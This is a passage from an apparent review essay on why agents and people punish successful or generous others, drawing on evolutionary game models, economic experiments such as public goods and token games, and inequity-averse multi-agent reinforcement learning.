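where V is the value of a good reputation. With the usual values and an error rate of 5%, V is 3 in a population that refuses bad recipients, and E punishes A if λ is above 0.45. If refusal were E's only weapon, λ would have to be above about 0.57. The option to punish therefore puts A at greater risk, because an E that is going to lose its good name anyway can take another 3 from A for only 1 more.

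In a population that punishes bad recipients, V is 6 and λ must be above 0.9. This population protects A about twice as well, but loses 0.2 per agent per round.

A norm that lets donors punish good recipients without losing reputation is stable only if α > c. With α = 1.5, a purely self-interested donor still prefers to help, because helping lowers its payoff less. But punishing A lowers E's payoff by only 0.5 more than helping A would, and it leaves A 6 worse off, so a λ of one twelfth is enough for E to punish. Even slight envy would therefore destabilize a norm that is stable among agents without envy.

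### When every type can punish every other

Many models of costly punishment rule out E by letting agents punish only defectors. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) showed how such punishment can become established if agents are free to stay out of the joint project. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) kept the option to stay out but let any agent punish any other.

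In each round, the computer draws a small group, five agents in the standard case. Cooperators pay c into a common pot, defectors take part without paying, and loners stay out for a fixed payoff σ. The computer multiplies the pot by r and splits it equally among those who took part. If only one agent takes part, everyone gets σ. Afterwards, each agent can pay α per target to reduce that target's payoff by β.

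With r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, five cooperators earn 2 each, five loners earn 1 each and five defectors earn nothing. Without punishment, the population cycles among the three strategies. Defectors invade cooperators because they share the pot without contributing, loners invade defectors because σ is greater than zero, and cooperators invade loners because a few cooperators in the same group earn more than σ.

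Each of the 24 strategies combines one of the three roles with a decision on whether to punish each role. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their strategies, and rare mutations introduced new ones. Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run mix for 100,000 random sets of payoffs. Without punishment, cooperators made up 34% of the population on average. Their share was 87% when only cooperators could punish and they could punish only defectors. With all 24 strategies available, it was again 34%.

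The three most common strategies were loners that punished only cooperators (21.8%), cooperators that punished only defectors (21.3%) and defectors that punished only loners (20.0%). Each punishes the type that would otherwise invade it. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is "mostly a self-interested tool for protecting oneself against potential competitors".

An invader spreads because it earns more, so these agents are in effect punishing those who would otherwise earn more than they do. Suppose two cooperators and three loners form a group, with α = 0.3 and β = 1. Without punishment, each cooperator earns 2 and each loner earns 1. If every loner punishes both cooperators, each loner drops to 0.4 and each cooperator to −1. The loners now earn less than before but more than the cooperators, so other agents will copy them.

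This resembles what E does to A, except that the loners punish agents for what they did, regardless of their payoffs. They would punish a cooperator that had lost money and leave a rich loner alone. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* comes closer to E's rule in that its punishment depends on payoff differences, but its aim is to improve on existing ways of punishing in public goods games.

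Strong punishment hurt cooperators in Rand and Nowak's model. Among the sets of payoffs that led to more than 65% cooperation, the average β (the harm done to the punished agent) was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. When punishment is severe, any type that is already common can use it to keep the others out. High cooperation required both weak punishment and a productive common pot.

If everybody has to take part and there are no loners, cooperation does even worse. Selection never favours it over defection, and the most common strategy is to defect and punish cooperators. But García and Traulsen found in 2012 that cooperators that punish defectors prevail if nobody can punish loners, even when defectors may punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak's result therefore depends on agents being able to punish those who have left the game. That seems reasonable for neighbours in a village but less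 so for trading partners who can go elsewhere.

Rand and Nowak also tested a prediction of the model on 196 people recruited online. Participants who had opted out of one public goods game spent more on punishing full contributors in the next one, which they could not leave. Rand and Nowak describe the evidence as preliminary, and people might punish contributors for reasons unrelated to evolved loner strategies.

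### Adding a reputation for contributing

Rand and Nowak's agents have no information about one another's past behavior. In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto gave 1,000 similar agents reputations. Contributing earns a reputation of 1. Defecting and staying out of the game each earn 0 or −1, depending on the norm. Groups of five play together for 11 rounds on average, and agents keep their reputations when their group breaks up. An agent can look at the average reputation of the rest of its group and contribute only if that average is high enough.

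Without reputation or punishment, agents contributed about 20% of the time and stayed out about half of the time. Adding every kind of punishment made contributions even rarer, which agrees with Rand and Nowak. Reputation alone raised contributions to about 40%, but only under the norm that rated defectors worse than loners (agents who stayed out). With both that norm and punishment, contributing became the most common action and staying out became rare. Combining reputation with punishment failed to promote contributions only when loners had a worse reputation than defectors.

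The agents in this cooperative population rarely punish. A few punish defectors or loners, and strategies that punish cooperators never last long. Podder and colleagues describe reputation as a substitute for punishment, because agents can respond to a bad group by staying out, which reduces no one's payoff.

Antisocial punishment declines in this model even though it does not harm the punisher's reputation, which records only whether an agent contributed, defected or stayed out. It probably declines because punishing every cooperator greatly reduces the punisher's payoff once nearly everyone cooperates. Each punishment costs the punisher 1, so an agent in a group with four contributors loses 4 per round, while each member of a fully cooperative group earns 2. An E that punished only a single leader would lose just 1 and take 2 from the leader. The model shows that cooperation can survive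 agents that punish every contributor, but a more selective E would be harder to eliminate.

The result also depends on random mutation continually producing new punishers, because existing ones keep turning into non-punishers, who do better. When Podder and colleagues lowered the mutation rate, cooperation fell.

### Adding a reputation for punishing

In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012), agents build a reputation for how they punish. A donor decides whether to help a recipient, and the recipient then decides whether to punish the donor. Each recipient punishes only donors that refused, only donors that helped, all donors, or none. With probability p, the donor knows in advance which kind of recipient it is facing.

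Some donors are opportunists. If they know that the recipient punishes refusal, they help it, and they refuse any other recipient they recognise. Suppose a population consists of opportunists that also refuse strangers, and one agent starts punishing refusals. The donors that recognise it will help, which brings it b each time. The rest will refuse, and punishing them costs it α each time. In a large population this is worthwhile if pb > (1 − p)α, or

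p > α/(α + b).

With b = 3 and α = 1, donors need to know the recipient's habits only a quarter of the time. Above the threshold in the simulations, agents began punishing defectors almost immediately, and cooperation followed, even when every punished donor was certain to retaliate. Hilbe and Traulsen obtained similar results for public goods games, though the threshold rose with group size.

Opportunists don't help an agent known for punishing its helpers, because they have nothing to gain by it. When agents were completely anonymous, strategies that punish cooperators became fairly common. There were hardly any cooperators left to punish, so these strategies did not lower an agent's payoff and spread by chance. Counting strategies therefore overstates how often agents in such a population punish cooperators.

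Hilbe and Traulsen's model also allows spite, meaning punishment of everyone, but it died out quickly. If an agent in a population of n gives up α to take β from someone else, the average payoff of the others falls by β/(n − 1). The agent therefore gains relative to that average only if β/(n − 1) is greater than α. With α = 1 and β = 3, that requires fewer than four agents. The first section described the same small-population advantage for agents that penalise a leader, and it disappears quickly as the population grows. Hilbe and Traulsen likewise found that spite needs anonymity, a small population and punishment that takes little from the punisher. They add that many laboratory experiments have all three features.

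But the prospect of a reputation for punishing helpers deters only agents that treat all helpers alike. If E punishes defectors, as everyone else does, but also punishes A, most donors still have good reason to help E. Only A has a reason to stop, and in a group of 80, A's help is a small part of what E receives. Hilbe and Traulsen's strategies do not allow for this favouritism. To protect A, donors would have to consider how E treats a particular third party, as they do under the norms that Ohtsuki and colleagues studied.

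### Free riding on antisocial punishment

Punishing A lowers the punisher's own payoff, so if several agents want to bring A down, each would rather leave it to the others. This second-order free riding, the usual weakness of punishing defectors, also weakens the punishment of cooperators. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) examines this on a square grid where players interact only with their neighbours. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and tends to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Players can be plain cooperators, plain defectors, cooperators that punish defectors, or defectors that punish cooperators.

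When the common pot multiplied contributions by 3.8, cooperators could survive without punishment by forming clusters, and defectors that punished cooperators rarely became established. At a factor of 3.0, cooperators could not survive on their own. If the only players were cooperators that punished defectors and defectors that punished cooperators, the defectors always won. When plain defectors were added, the punishing cooperators took over the whole grid for a sizeable range of costs and fines.

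The plain defectors act as a buffer between cooperators and punishing defectors. Punishing defectors have no one to punish when no cooperators are nearby, so they earn as much as plain defectors. Next to a cluster of cooperators, punishing reduces their earnings, and plain defectors do better and replace them. The cooperators can't beat punishing defectors, but they can beat plain ones, so the cluster grows outwards behind a thin layer of plain defectors. Once the last punishing defector is gone, the cooperators replace the plain defectors too.

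Cooperators can therefore do better when punishing takes more from the punisher's own payoff, because the defectors that punish them are replaced faster. If punishers lose little relative to the fine they impose, punishing defectors may win, or the three types may keep replacing one another across the grid. If punishers lose too much, cooperators can't defend themselves.

This depends on local interaction. When any player can meet any other, Szolnoki and Perc find that both types of cooperator die out unless the multiplication factor exceeds the group size of five. Such a population has no boundary for plain defectors to occupy. The grid also has to be large, because the early stages nearly wipe out the cooperators. In one run with 640,000 players, they recovered from a single surviving cluster. A group as small as A to E would probably never reach the recovery stage.

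Local interaction doesn't favour every kind of punishment by outsiders, either. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) compares players that punish defecting neighbours with players that punish their neighbours' defecting neighbours. Indirect punishment did better only when both the cost and the fine were low. At higher costs, the punishers at the edge of a cluster had to pay to punish too many targets. All targets in the model are defectors, so it doesn't directly test E.

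### Could a norm against success be stable?

Agents no longer gain by leaving punishment to others if the group also punishes those who fail to punish. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that this can sustain any rule, as long as being punished for breaking the rule is worse than following it. When nearly everyone follows the rule and punishes both those who break it and those who don't punish, each agent does better by doing the same. The rule could be to share food or to paint one's door blue.

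The argument is much weaker if agents don't punish non-punishers. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the 1992 results, punishment can spread at first if it benefits the punisher, but it cannot exceed a modest frequency because cooperators that don't punish exploit those that do.

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, the norms that call for punishment have the structure Boyd and Richerson describe. An agent that fails to punish a bad recipient gets a bad reputation itself, and the next donor punishes it. The same formulas can therefore be used to test a norm that penalizes success. Suppose donors help good recipients and punish bad ones. Observers consider an agent good if it followed this rule on its last turn and is not currently ahead, and bad otherwise. Assume that a share s of agents is ahead at any time through luck alone, and that observers make no other mistakes.

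An agent that follows the rule has a good reputation with probability 1 − s, and one that breaks it always has a bad one. Following the rule is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − s)(b + β) > c and (1 − s)(b + β) > α.

With b = 3, c = 1, α = 1 and β = 3, this holds as long as s is below five sixths. A norm against success can therefore be stable even if it treats most of the population as leaders.

Average earnings, however, are (1 − s)(b − c) − s(α + β). If one agent in five is ahead, average earnings fall from 2 to 0.8. If the group treats everyone above the median as ahead, s is one half and average earnings are −1. Every member would then be better off if they all stopped helping and punishing, but an agent that stopped punishing leaders alone would become a target itself.

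Boyd and Richerson's argument applies less neatly to a norm against being ahead than to most other norms, because agents only partly control whether they are ahead. When agents obey a norm against refusing help, punishment is needed only after mistakes. Under a norm against being ahead, there will be agents to punish as long as luck plays a part. If agents can avoid the lead by helping less, however, they may do so, and punishment will become rare. Someone counting only punishments would then see almost no loss from the norm, even though the group would lose b − c for every act of help that no longer took place.

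Hilbe and Traulsen argue that punishment cannot make every behaviour a common norm. In their view, opportunists will stop punishing helpful acts because they benefit when others help. This is a good reason to doubt that self-interested agents would drift into a norm against success when their reputations are at stake, but a weaker reason to expect an established norm to collapse, since agents in their model lose nothing by failing to punish. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed all possible strategies in a public goods game with punishment. They found that coordinated punishment could emerge from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability.

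A bad norm can also disappear because agents leave the group that follows it. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups, one that refused to help bad recipients and one that punished them. Agents interacted only within their own group, but they sometimes compared payoffs with the other group and could move there, adopting its norm. The more efficient norm quickly replaced the other. By the same logic, a group that punishes its leaders and earns 0.8 per agent should lose members to one that doesn't and earns 2, provided that agents can see the difference in payoffs and are free to move.

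## Experiments in which people punish those who do well

The models in the previous two sections start from agents that care only about their own payoff, and they represent envy by an assumed number, λ, the value E puts on each unit that A loses. Experiments with people give some idea of how large λ is. Many people pay to make others poorer even when they gain nothing by it. Sometimes they target the richest member of the group and sometimes the most generous, who in most experiments is a different person.

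### Taking from people who were lucky

The evidence for levelling, or bringing down those at the top, is strongest where nobody has had a chance to cooperate or defect. In *Egalitarian motives in humans*, Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007) put 120 students into groups of four, and a computer gave each student a random income that the whole group could see. Each student could then buy up to ten negative and ten positive tokens for every other member. Each token cost the buyer one unit. A negative token took three units from the recipient, and a positive token added three. The computer formed new groups in each of the five rounds so that no two students met twice, and nobody knew what anyone had done before, so students had no reputation to protect and could not reward or punish anyone for past behaviour.

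Even so, 68% of the students reduced someone's income at least once, and 74% increased someone's. Above-average earners received 71% of the negative tokens. Students who earned about ten units more than the rest of their group received 8.9 negative tokens on average, compared with 1.6 for those who earned at least ten units less. For each unit that a student earned above the others' average, the others took away nearly three quarters of a unit. This pattern did not fade as the students gained experience.

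An agent that cares only about its own payoff and the target's losses will pay 1 to remove 3 only if λ is at least one third. Under the assumptions of the previous section, E would punish a leader in good standing if λ was above 0.45. Dawes and colleagues' result therefore shows that many people have enough envy, or something that works like it, to punish a lucky leader anonymously. It doesn't show whether the same people would do so if they risked losing their good reputation.

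Envy can't explain why the students also gave money away, because someone who pays 1 to give a poorer person 3 ends up worse off relative to everybody. Dawes and colleagues also asked the students how they would feel about meeting a group member who had received 37 tokens when they themselves had received 23. Three quarters said they would be at least somewhat annoyed, compared with 46% when the gap was three tokens. Students who reported annoyance or anger at the large gap spent 26% more than the others on reducing above-average incomes, and 70% more on raising below-average ones. This looks like a preference for equality, but such a preference doesn't explain why below-average earners sent negative tokens to other below-average earners 12.2% of the time.

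A preference for equality can support cooperation even if no one intends it to, because the richest players in a public goods game are usually free riders. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) had the same people play an income-equality game and a public goods game with punishment, and those who cared about equality were the most willing to punish free riders. The same preference works against helpers in groups where good information about reputations has made them richer than others.

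The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gives levelling a much larger role. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that foraging bands are egalitarian because ordinary members unite against anyone who tries to dominate them, which he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. They begin by criticizing and ridiculing the person, and if that fails they may ignore his orders, drive him out or even kill him. In a well-known example, the !Kung of the Kalahari eat the meat that a successful hunter brings home but belittle it, however good it is, so that he does not start to think of himself as a chief. The hunter continues to hunt despite this treatment.

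This is close to what E did when it told the others that A's help was worthless. In Boehm's account, the penalty works because those who impose it lose almost nothing and it lowers the hunter's standing before he can use it to control others. But the evidence is observational, and nobody has compared similar bands with and without ridicule. The people punished in Boehm's account are also mostly bullies and boasters. His account supports stopping people from turning success into power, but E's aim is broader because E would also punish a modest leader.

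### Burning other people's money

The economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested how much people would pay just to destroy someone else's earnings. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), players in groups of four first earned money by betting, and the experimenters gave some of them an arbitrary advantage. Each player could then pay to "burn" the others' money anonymously. The price varied between sessions, up to a quarter of the amount destroyed.

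Most players burned some of other players' money, and richer players lost more. Those who burned money, especially those without the advantage, also seemed to consider whether the target deserved the money. At the highest price, burning makes sense for an agent with a λ of at least one quarter, so the result is roughly in line with the token experiment.

Zizzo and Oswald's experiment is good evidence that people will destroy wealth for no material gain, but weaker evidence about why they do it. Players could destroy money but not give any away, so some may have burned other players' money because the experiment gave them nothing else to do. Dawes and colleagues included positive tokens partly to avoid this problem. Zizzo and Oswald's players also chose without knowing what the others would do, so someone who expected others to burn their money could have been retaliating in advance.

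### Punishing the largest contributors

In public goods games, some people punish those who have given the most to the group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and after each round a player could pay 1 to take 3 from another. The experimenters counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

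In some cities, people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* gives Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich as examples of places where groups quickly learned to benefit from cooperating, and Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens as places where a substantial share of participants punished people more generous than themselves. Herrmann and colleagues found that in some cities antisocial punishment cancelled out the rise in cooperation that punishment usually brings.

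Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy in a commentary on the study, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on democratic measures and yet had relatively little antisocial punishment. Sixteen groups of students are too few to separate the effect of democracy from the other differences between countries.

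The definition of antisocial punishment also makes it hard to tell how often people were punishing a leader. If two players each contribute 5 out of 20 and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial. In a group of four, a player who dislikes contributors in general may also punish the top one because there are so few targets.

*Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the top contributor in a group of twelve attracts extra punishment. The 118 players got new partners after every round, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular person. Overall, players who contributed more received less punishment (a rank correlation of −0.665), but among the top quarter of contributions the relationship reversed (+0.254). Contributions around the lower edge of the top quarter drew the least punishment.

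The extra punishment was small. The highest contributors received 0.31 penalty marks per round, compared with 0.16 for those between them and the median. Those who contributed far more than the rest received 0.47. The average across all players was about 1.6 marks, so even these contributors received far fewer than free riders. Punishment raised the average contribution from 6.11 to 11.86 Czech crowns per round.

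Most of the harm to high contributors came from a minority of players. Kuběna and colleagues classed 25 players as malicious, and 15 of these punished the highest contributor at least once. The malicious players contributed the least and also punished other low contributors. A group with a few such players can still cooperate, but its most generous member has a reason to give slightly less.

### What the designs can say about motives

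If a person pays to punish someone who is doing well, the motive could be a desire for equality, retaliation, spite or a wish to lower a rival's standing. People with different motives would be expected to choose different targets.

A desire for equality can't explain attacks on the largest contributors. In the first section's public goods game, the holdout finished €1.00 ahead of each contributor. If the holdout pays €0.10 to take €0.30 from one of them, the gap between the two grows to €1.20. Kuběna and colleagues make the same argument. So although Dawes and colleagues' levellers and Herrmann and colleagues' antisocial punishers both penalise people who are ahead, they are doing nearly opposite things, because the levellers target people with higher payoffs and the antisocial punishers target people who contribute more.

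Retaliation probably explains part of the antisocial punishment in groups that stay together. A free rider who has lost money to punishment may strike back at the high contributors, who are the most likely to have punished them. Kuběna and colleagues review experiments that added a separate stage for hitting back. Players then used less antisocial punishment in the ordinary stage, but made up the difference in the new one. Retaliation is a much weaker explanation for Kuběna and colleagues' own results, because they changed the groups every round. Dawes and colleagues also found that receiving negative tokens in one round did not lead students to send more in the next.

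Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to separate the motives by having 2,010 people in Britain and the United States each play six short games. In every game, another player either stole £0.20 or did nothing, and the participant could pay £0.10 to destroy some of that player's money, usually £0.30. The games differed in whether the thief ended up ahead of the participant, whether a computer had made the choice, whether the victim was someone else, and whether the punishment destroyed more money than it cost. Each participant made twelve decisions, and each motive should produce a different pattern of decisions.

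| Strategy | Whom it punishes | Punishments in twelve decisions | People who followed it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | nobody | 0 | 873 |
| Egalitarian | thieves, if it makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 2 | 136 |
| Avoid being behind | a thief who is now richer than the participant | 1 | 129 |
| Norm-enforcing | anyone who chose to steal | 5 | 24 |
| Deterrent | anyone who chose to steal from the participant | 4 | 15 |
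| Revenge | anyone who gained at the participant's expense, even by a computer's choice | 5 | 11 |
| Competitive | anyone, if it improves the participant's relative position | 10 | 4 |
| Seek an advantage | a thief who has drawn level with the participant | 2 | 2 |
| Antisocial | only players who did not steal | 6 | 0 |

The other 816 people did not match any strategy exactly. Of the 321 who matched one that involves punishing, more than four fifths followed one of the two strategies that reduce inequality. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a strategy that involves one or two punishments is easier to match than one that involves ten. But the egalitarian and advantage-seeking strategies both involve two, and 136 people followed the egalitarian strategy while only two followed the advantage-seeking one. When Claessens and colleagues allowed for occasional slips, the egalitarian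 strategy was still the most common way of punishing, but norm enforcement and advantage-seeking came next.

These games can't show whether people would level down an honest leader, because the only players who ever finished ahead of the participant were thieves. The leaders in Dawes and colleagues' experiment had done nothing good or bad. An experiment closer to the case of A and E would need a leader who got rich by helping others.

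Spite, the desire to harm someone for its own sake, is the hardest motive to identify, because researchers mostly infer it when other explanations fail. One test is to make the target's fine equal to the punisher's fee, so that punishing can't improve the punisher's position relative to the target. Kuběna and colleagues describe an earlier public goods experiment in which antisocial punishment made up 22% of spending on punishment when fines were around three times the fee, and disappeared when the two were equal. This suggests that the punishers wanted to get ahead of their targets, not just to harm them. But Claessens and colleagues found no such drop in the punishment of people who hadn't stolen, and they conclude that no single motive accounts for it.

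The fee also hides some of the demand for punishment. Among people who never punished, 72% said they had not wanted to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free. Most people are therefore more willing to punish than their behaviour in these games suggests, at least when the target is a thief. This matters for rating systems, where raters usually lose nothing by marking someone down.

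### Lowering a rival's standing

People may also attack a generous person for making them look bad by comparison. Raihani and Power (2021), in *No good deed goes unpunished*, argue that a good reputation is a positional good, meaning its value depends on how it compares with other people's. One person's generosity can then harm everyone else's reputation even if they benefit from it materially.

In an experiment by Parks and Stone, players in a public goods game could vote to expel a member, and they often chose the most generous one. One player explained, "He makes us all look bad." In other experiments, outsiders who watched a public goods game rarely punished the most cooperative players. Outsiders can't contribute, so nobody compares their generosity with the players'.

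The most direct test is Pleasant and Barclay's *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018). Participants played a public goods game with punishment, and in one condition an observer would then choose one of them as a partner for a trust game. In a trust game, one player sends money, which is multiplied, and the other decides how much to return. Raihani and Power report that antisocial punishment was most common when participants were being considered as partners. According to Pleasant and Barclay, neither differences in contributions nor confusion about the rules could explain the increase.

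Low contributors who want to be chosen as partners can either give more or punish high contributors so that they give less. A desire for equality can't explain this result, for the reason given above, and neither can retaliation or general spite, which should have been present in both conditions. The result is therefore the best evidence that people penalise success for strategic reasons. It also suggests that partner selection, which usually encourages generosity, gives some people a reason to suppress it in others.

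Observers may also distrust generosity. Raihani and Power review studies in which people gave less credit for good deeds that the helper had advertised or profited from. Lavish gifts can be a bid for dominance, and in some societies people turn them down for that reason. Someone who punishes a very generous person may be trying to stop that person from gaining power over them, much as Boehm's foragers do. Nobody can turn a contribution into power in an anonymous public goods game, so the suspicion would be misplaced there, but players might still bring it from everyday life.

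### How observers judge punishers

The experiments so far mostly hide the punisher's identity, so they provide little evidence about what would happen to E's own reputation. People seem to judge refusals of help rather crudely. Milinski describes an experiment from 2001 in which groups of six played the donation game with a seventh player who had secret instructions to always refuse help. Players who turned this player away were refused help themselves almost as often as image scoring predicts, although under the standing rule observers should not have blamed them. They seemed to expect this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often.

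Milinski thinks people use image scoring because a long record of helping is easy to judge even if some of it is missing. If people also judge refusals this way outside the laboratory, E would lose about as much by refusing A as by refusing a known cheat.

Observers are less consistent about costly punishment. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) recruited 2,253 people online. A first player split $0.50 with a stranger, either equally or by keeping $0.45. A third party with $0.50 could then spend up to $0.45 on fining an unfair splitter or, in a separate condition, on compensating the victim. Each cent the third party spent took one cent from the splitter or gave one cent to the victim. Afterwards a bystander played a trust game with one of two third parties. Depending on the condition, the bystander didn't know what the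 third parties had done, knew but was given a partner at random, or knew and could choose a partner.

Third parties spent an average of 9 cents on punishing and 16 cents on helping. They spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know what they had done. The chance to be chosen added another 3 cents, which was not statistically significant. Bystanders chose the third party who had helped more in 63 of 65 cases, and the one who had punished more in 36 of 56. Both kinds of spending predicted how much money people returned in the trust game, but failing to help was a stronger sign of untrustworthiness than failing to punish.

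Punishing an unfair person improves a punisher's reputation a little, but people don't compete to do it. Earlier experiments had found people competing to be generous, but Batistoni and colleagues did not find that either. They suggest that being chosen may not have been valuable enough, because bystanders were free to send nothing. About a third of the third parties failed a question about how their spending worked, but excluding them did not change the result.

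This is consistent with Pleasant and Barclay's finding, although the two may seem to conflict. A person who wants to be chosen gains only a little by fining a cheat, because observers are unsure what to conclude about the punisher from the fine. Fining a generous rival can help the punisher in another way, by making the rival less generous. Batistoni and colleagues let people punish only unfair splitters, so their results don't show how much people lose by punishing somebody generous.

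People who can be replaced easily have more reason to avoid looking harsh. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) review studies in which people tended to avoid choosing punishers to receive money, though they sometimes preferred them as providers. In their own experiment, with 519 Americans and 520 Japanese, participants who thought that people around them could easily find new partners returned more in a trust game and punished less. Participants' beliefs about their own society mattered more than being told that partners could switch during the experiment.

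### When people have reputations to build

In 2006, Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested how people use punishment when they can also reward one another or refuse to help based on reputation. Over 20 rounds, some groups played a public goods game with punishment, while others also played a game of indirect reciprocity, in which players could refuse to help anyone who had not contributed. According to Milinski's summary, the groups that played both games punished far less, much as reputation replaced most punishment in Podder and colleagues' model. When they did punish, they mainly targeted free riders, and punished them more severely than groups in any other condition did. When players could choose between arrangements, they preferred having both reputation and punishment.

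Reputation seems to have protected contributors here, while in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment it put them at greater risk. This is plausibly because the rewards were shared out differently, though neither experiment tested this. In a game of indirect reciprocity, everyone with a good name can receive help, so A's good reputation takes nothing away from E. When an observer chooses a partner, E can't have a place that goes to A. Penalties for success should therefore be more common when there are few places and everyone wants the same ones.

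Laboratory groups are made up of strangers, and people who know each other may behave differently. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Participants looked at photographs of the adults in their community and marked those they considered especially generous or selfish. They also received 15,000 pesos, about $3, which they could secretly spend on tokens that each cost 1,000 pesos and took 4,000 from a person of their choice.

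In three of the communities, people were clearly less likely to punish those they personally considered generous and much more likely to punish those they considered selfish. Punishment was too rare in the fourth to tell. A generous reputation in the community as a whole gave no such protection. In the coastal community, people whom many others rated as generous were punished somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.23 and an 89% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.41. (In their discussion, Redhead and colleagues attribute this result to the lowland community, but the estimate they report there is 0.05, with an interval that includes zero.)

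Redhead and colleagues call the association unexpected and offer two explanations. It could be antisocial punishment of the kind found in public goods games, or some wealthy people may seem generous to part of the community and selfish to the rest. The second explanation has some support, because people on the coast who were widely rated as generous were also widely rated as selfish. Coastal punishers also tended to take more from others and give less. The researchers suggest that these punishers may have been needier people who saw both taking and punishing as ways of levelling down the wealthy, but they lacked the data on individual need to check this.

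Coastal residents were particularly unlikely to punish someone they had personally marked as generous, so the extra punishment of people with a reputation for generosity probably came from those who did not share the majority's opinion. This also counts against envy of acknowledged generosity as the explanation. E, by contrast, punishes A while knowing how much A has helped. The result may also be due to chance. If there were no real associations, at least one of four such intervals would still exclude zero about a third of the time.

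## Learning agents built to mind their relative position

The Q-learners in the first section gained nothing from another agent's loss, so they had no direct reason to penalise a leader. A designer can give them one by making their reward depend on how they compare with others. An agent with such a reward gets less of it whenever a rival is ahead, and learns by trial and error how to respond. Its position is much like that of the people who paid to reduce what lucky strangers had.

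### A reward with envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started this line of work. They took a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first dislike envy and the second guilt. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the reward

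u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where the sums run over all other agents j. Here r_i is what the game paid agent i at this step, and e_i is a running score of how well it has done recently. In this section, α and β are the strengths of envy and guilt, not the cost and fine of punishment as in earlier sections.

The running score is there because agents rarely earn anything at the same moment. If they compared only the latest rewards, whoever had just eaten an apple would look rich and everybody else poor. Each agent's score therefore fades gradually and rises with new rewards:

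e_i ← ρe_i + r_i,

with ρ between 0 and 1. All agents can see all scores at every step. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes envy a hundred times as strong as guilt.

Suppose A, B and E have scores of 10, 5 and 0, and A now eats an apple worth 1. With ρ = 0.8 and both kinds of aversion switched on, the step works out as follows.

| Agent | New score | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Reward it learns from |
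|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B | 4 | 12.5 | 0.1 | −12.6 |
| E | 0 | 32.5 | 0 | −32.5 |

E has lost nothing in the game, but it learns from a reward of −32.5. If E fines A, E loses 1 and A loses 50 (the amounts in the games described below). If nobody eats at the next step, E's reward is about −12.5 with the fine and −26 without it. An agent that counted only its own payoff would be 1 worse off for fining A.

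The formula makes fining attractive even when a rival's lead is very small. In a group of five with α = 5, an agent with one rival ahead of it loses 1.25 per step for each apple of the rival's lead. A fine removes this loss but takes 1 from the agent that imposes it, so fining is worthwhile within one step if the lead exceeds 0.8 apples, regardless of how the rival got its apples.

### A river and an orchard

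Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two simulated worlds, each with five agents that see only the squares around them. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing when waste fills a river some distance from the field. An agent has to leave the apples to clean the river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. An empty square has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three others are close by, 0.5% if there is one, and 0% if there are none. An agent that eats every apple in a patch earns a lot quickly, but the apples there don't grow back for anyone.

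In both games, an agent can fire a beam that fines any agent it hits. Nobody keeps a record of who fined whom, so punishing others can't damage an agent's reputation, although the target might fire back.

Guilt helped in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents arrived at a division of labour in which two regularly cleaned. This needed a mostly guilty group, because a selfish agent can stay in the field and eat the food that the others' cleaning makes possible. Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, but it worked well in Harvest, where guilt helped only slightly. One envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable.

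This seems to depend on what a high score indicates in each game and what agents can learn from a fine. An agent that overharvests pulls ahead as it does the damage, so an envious neighbour has a reason to fine it immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared. As calculated earlier for the donation game, wealth is a sign of defection when agents can't act on good information about behaviour, and in this orchard punishing the rich mostly means punishing defectors.

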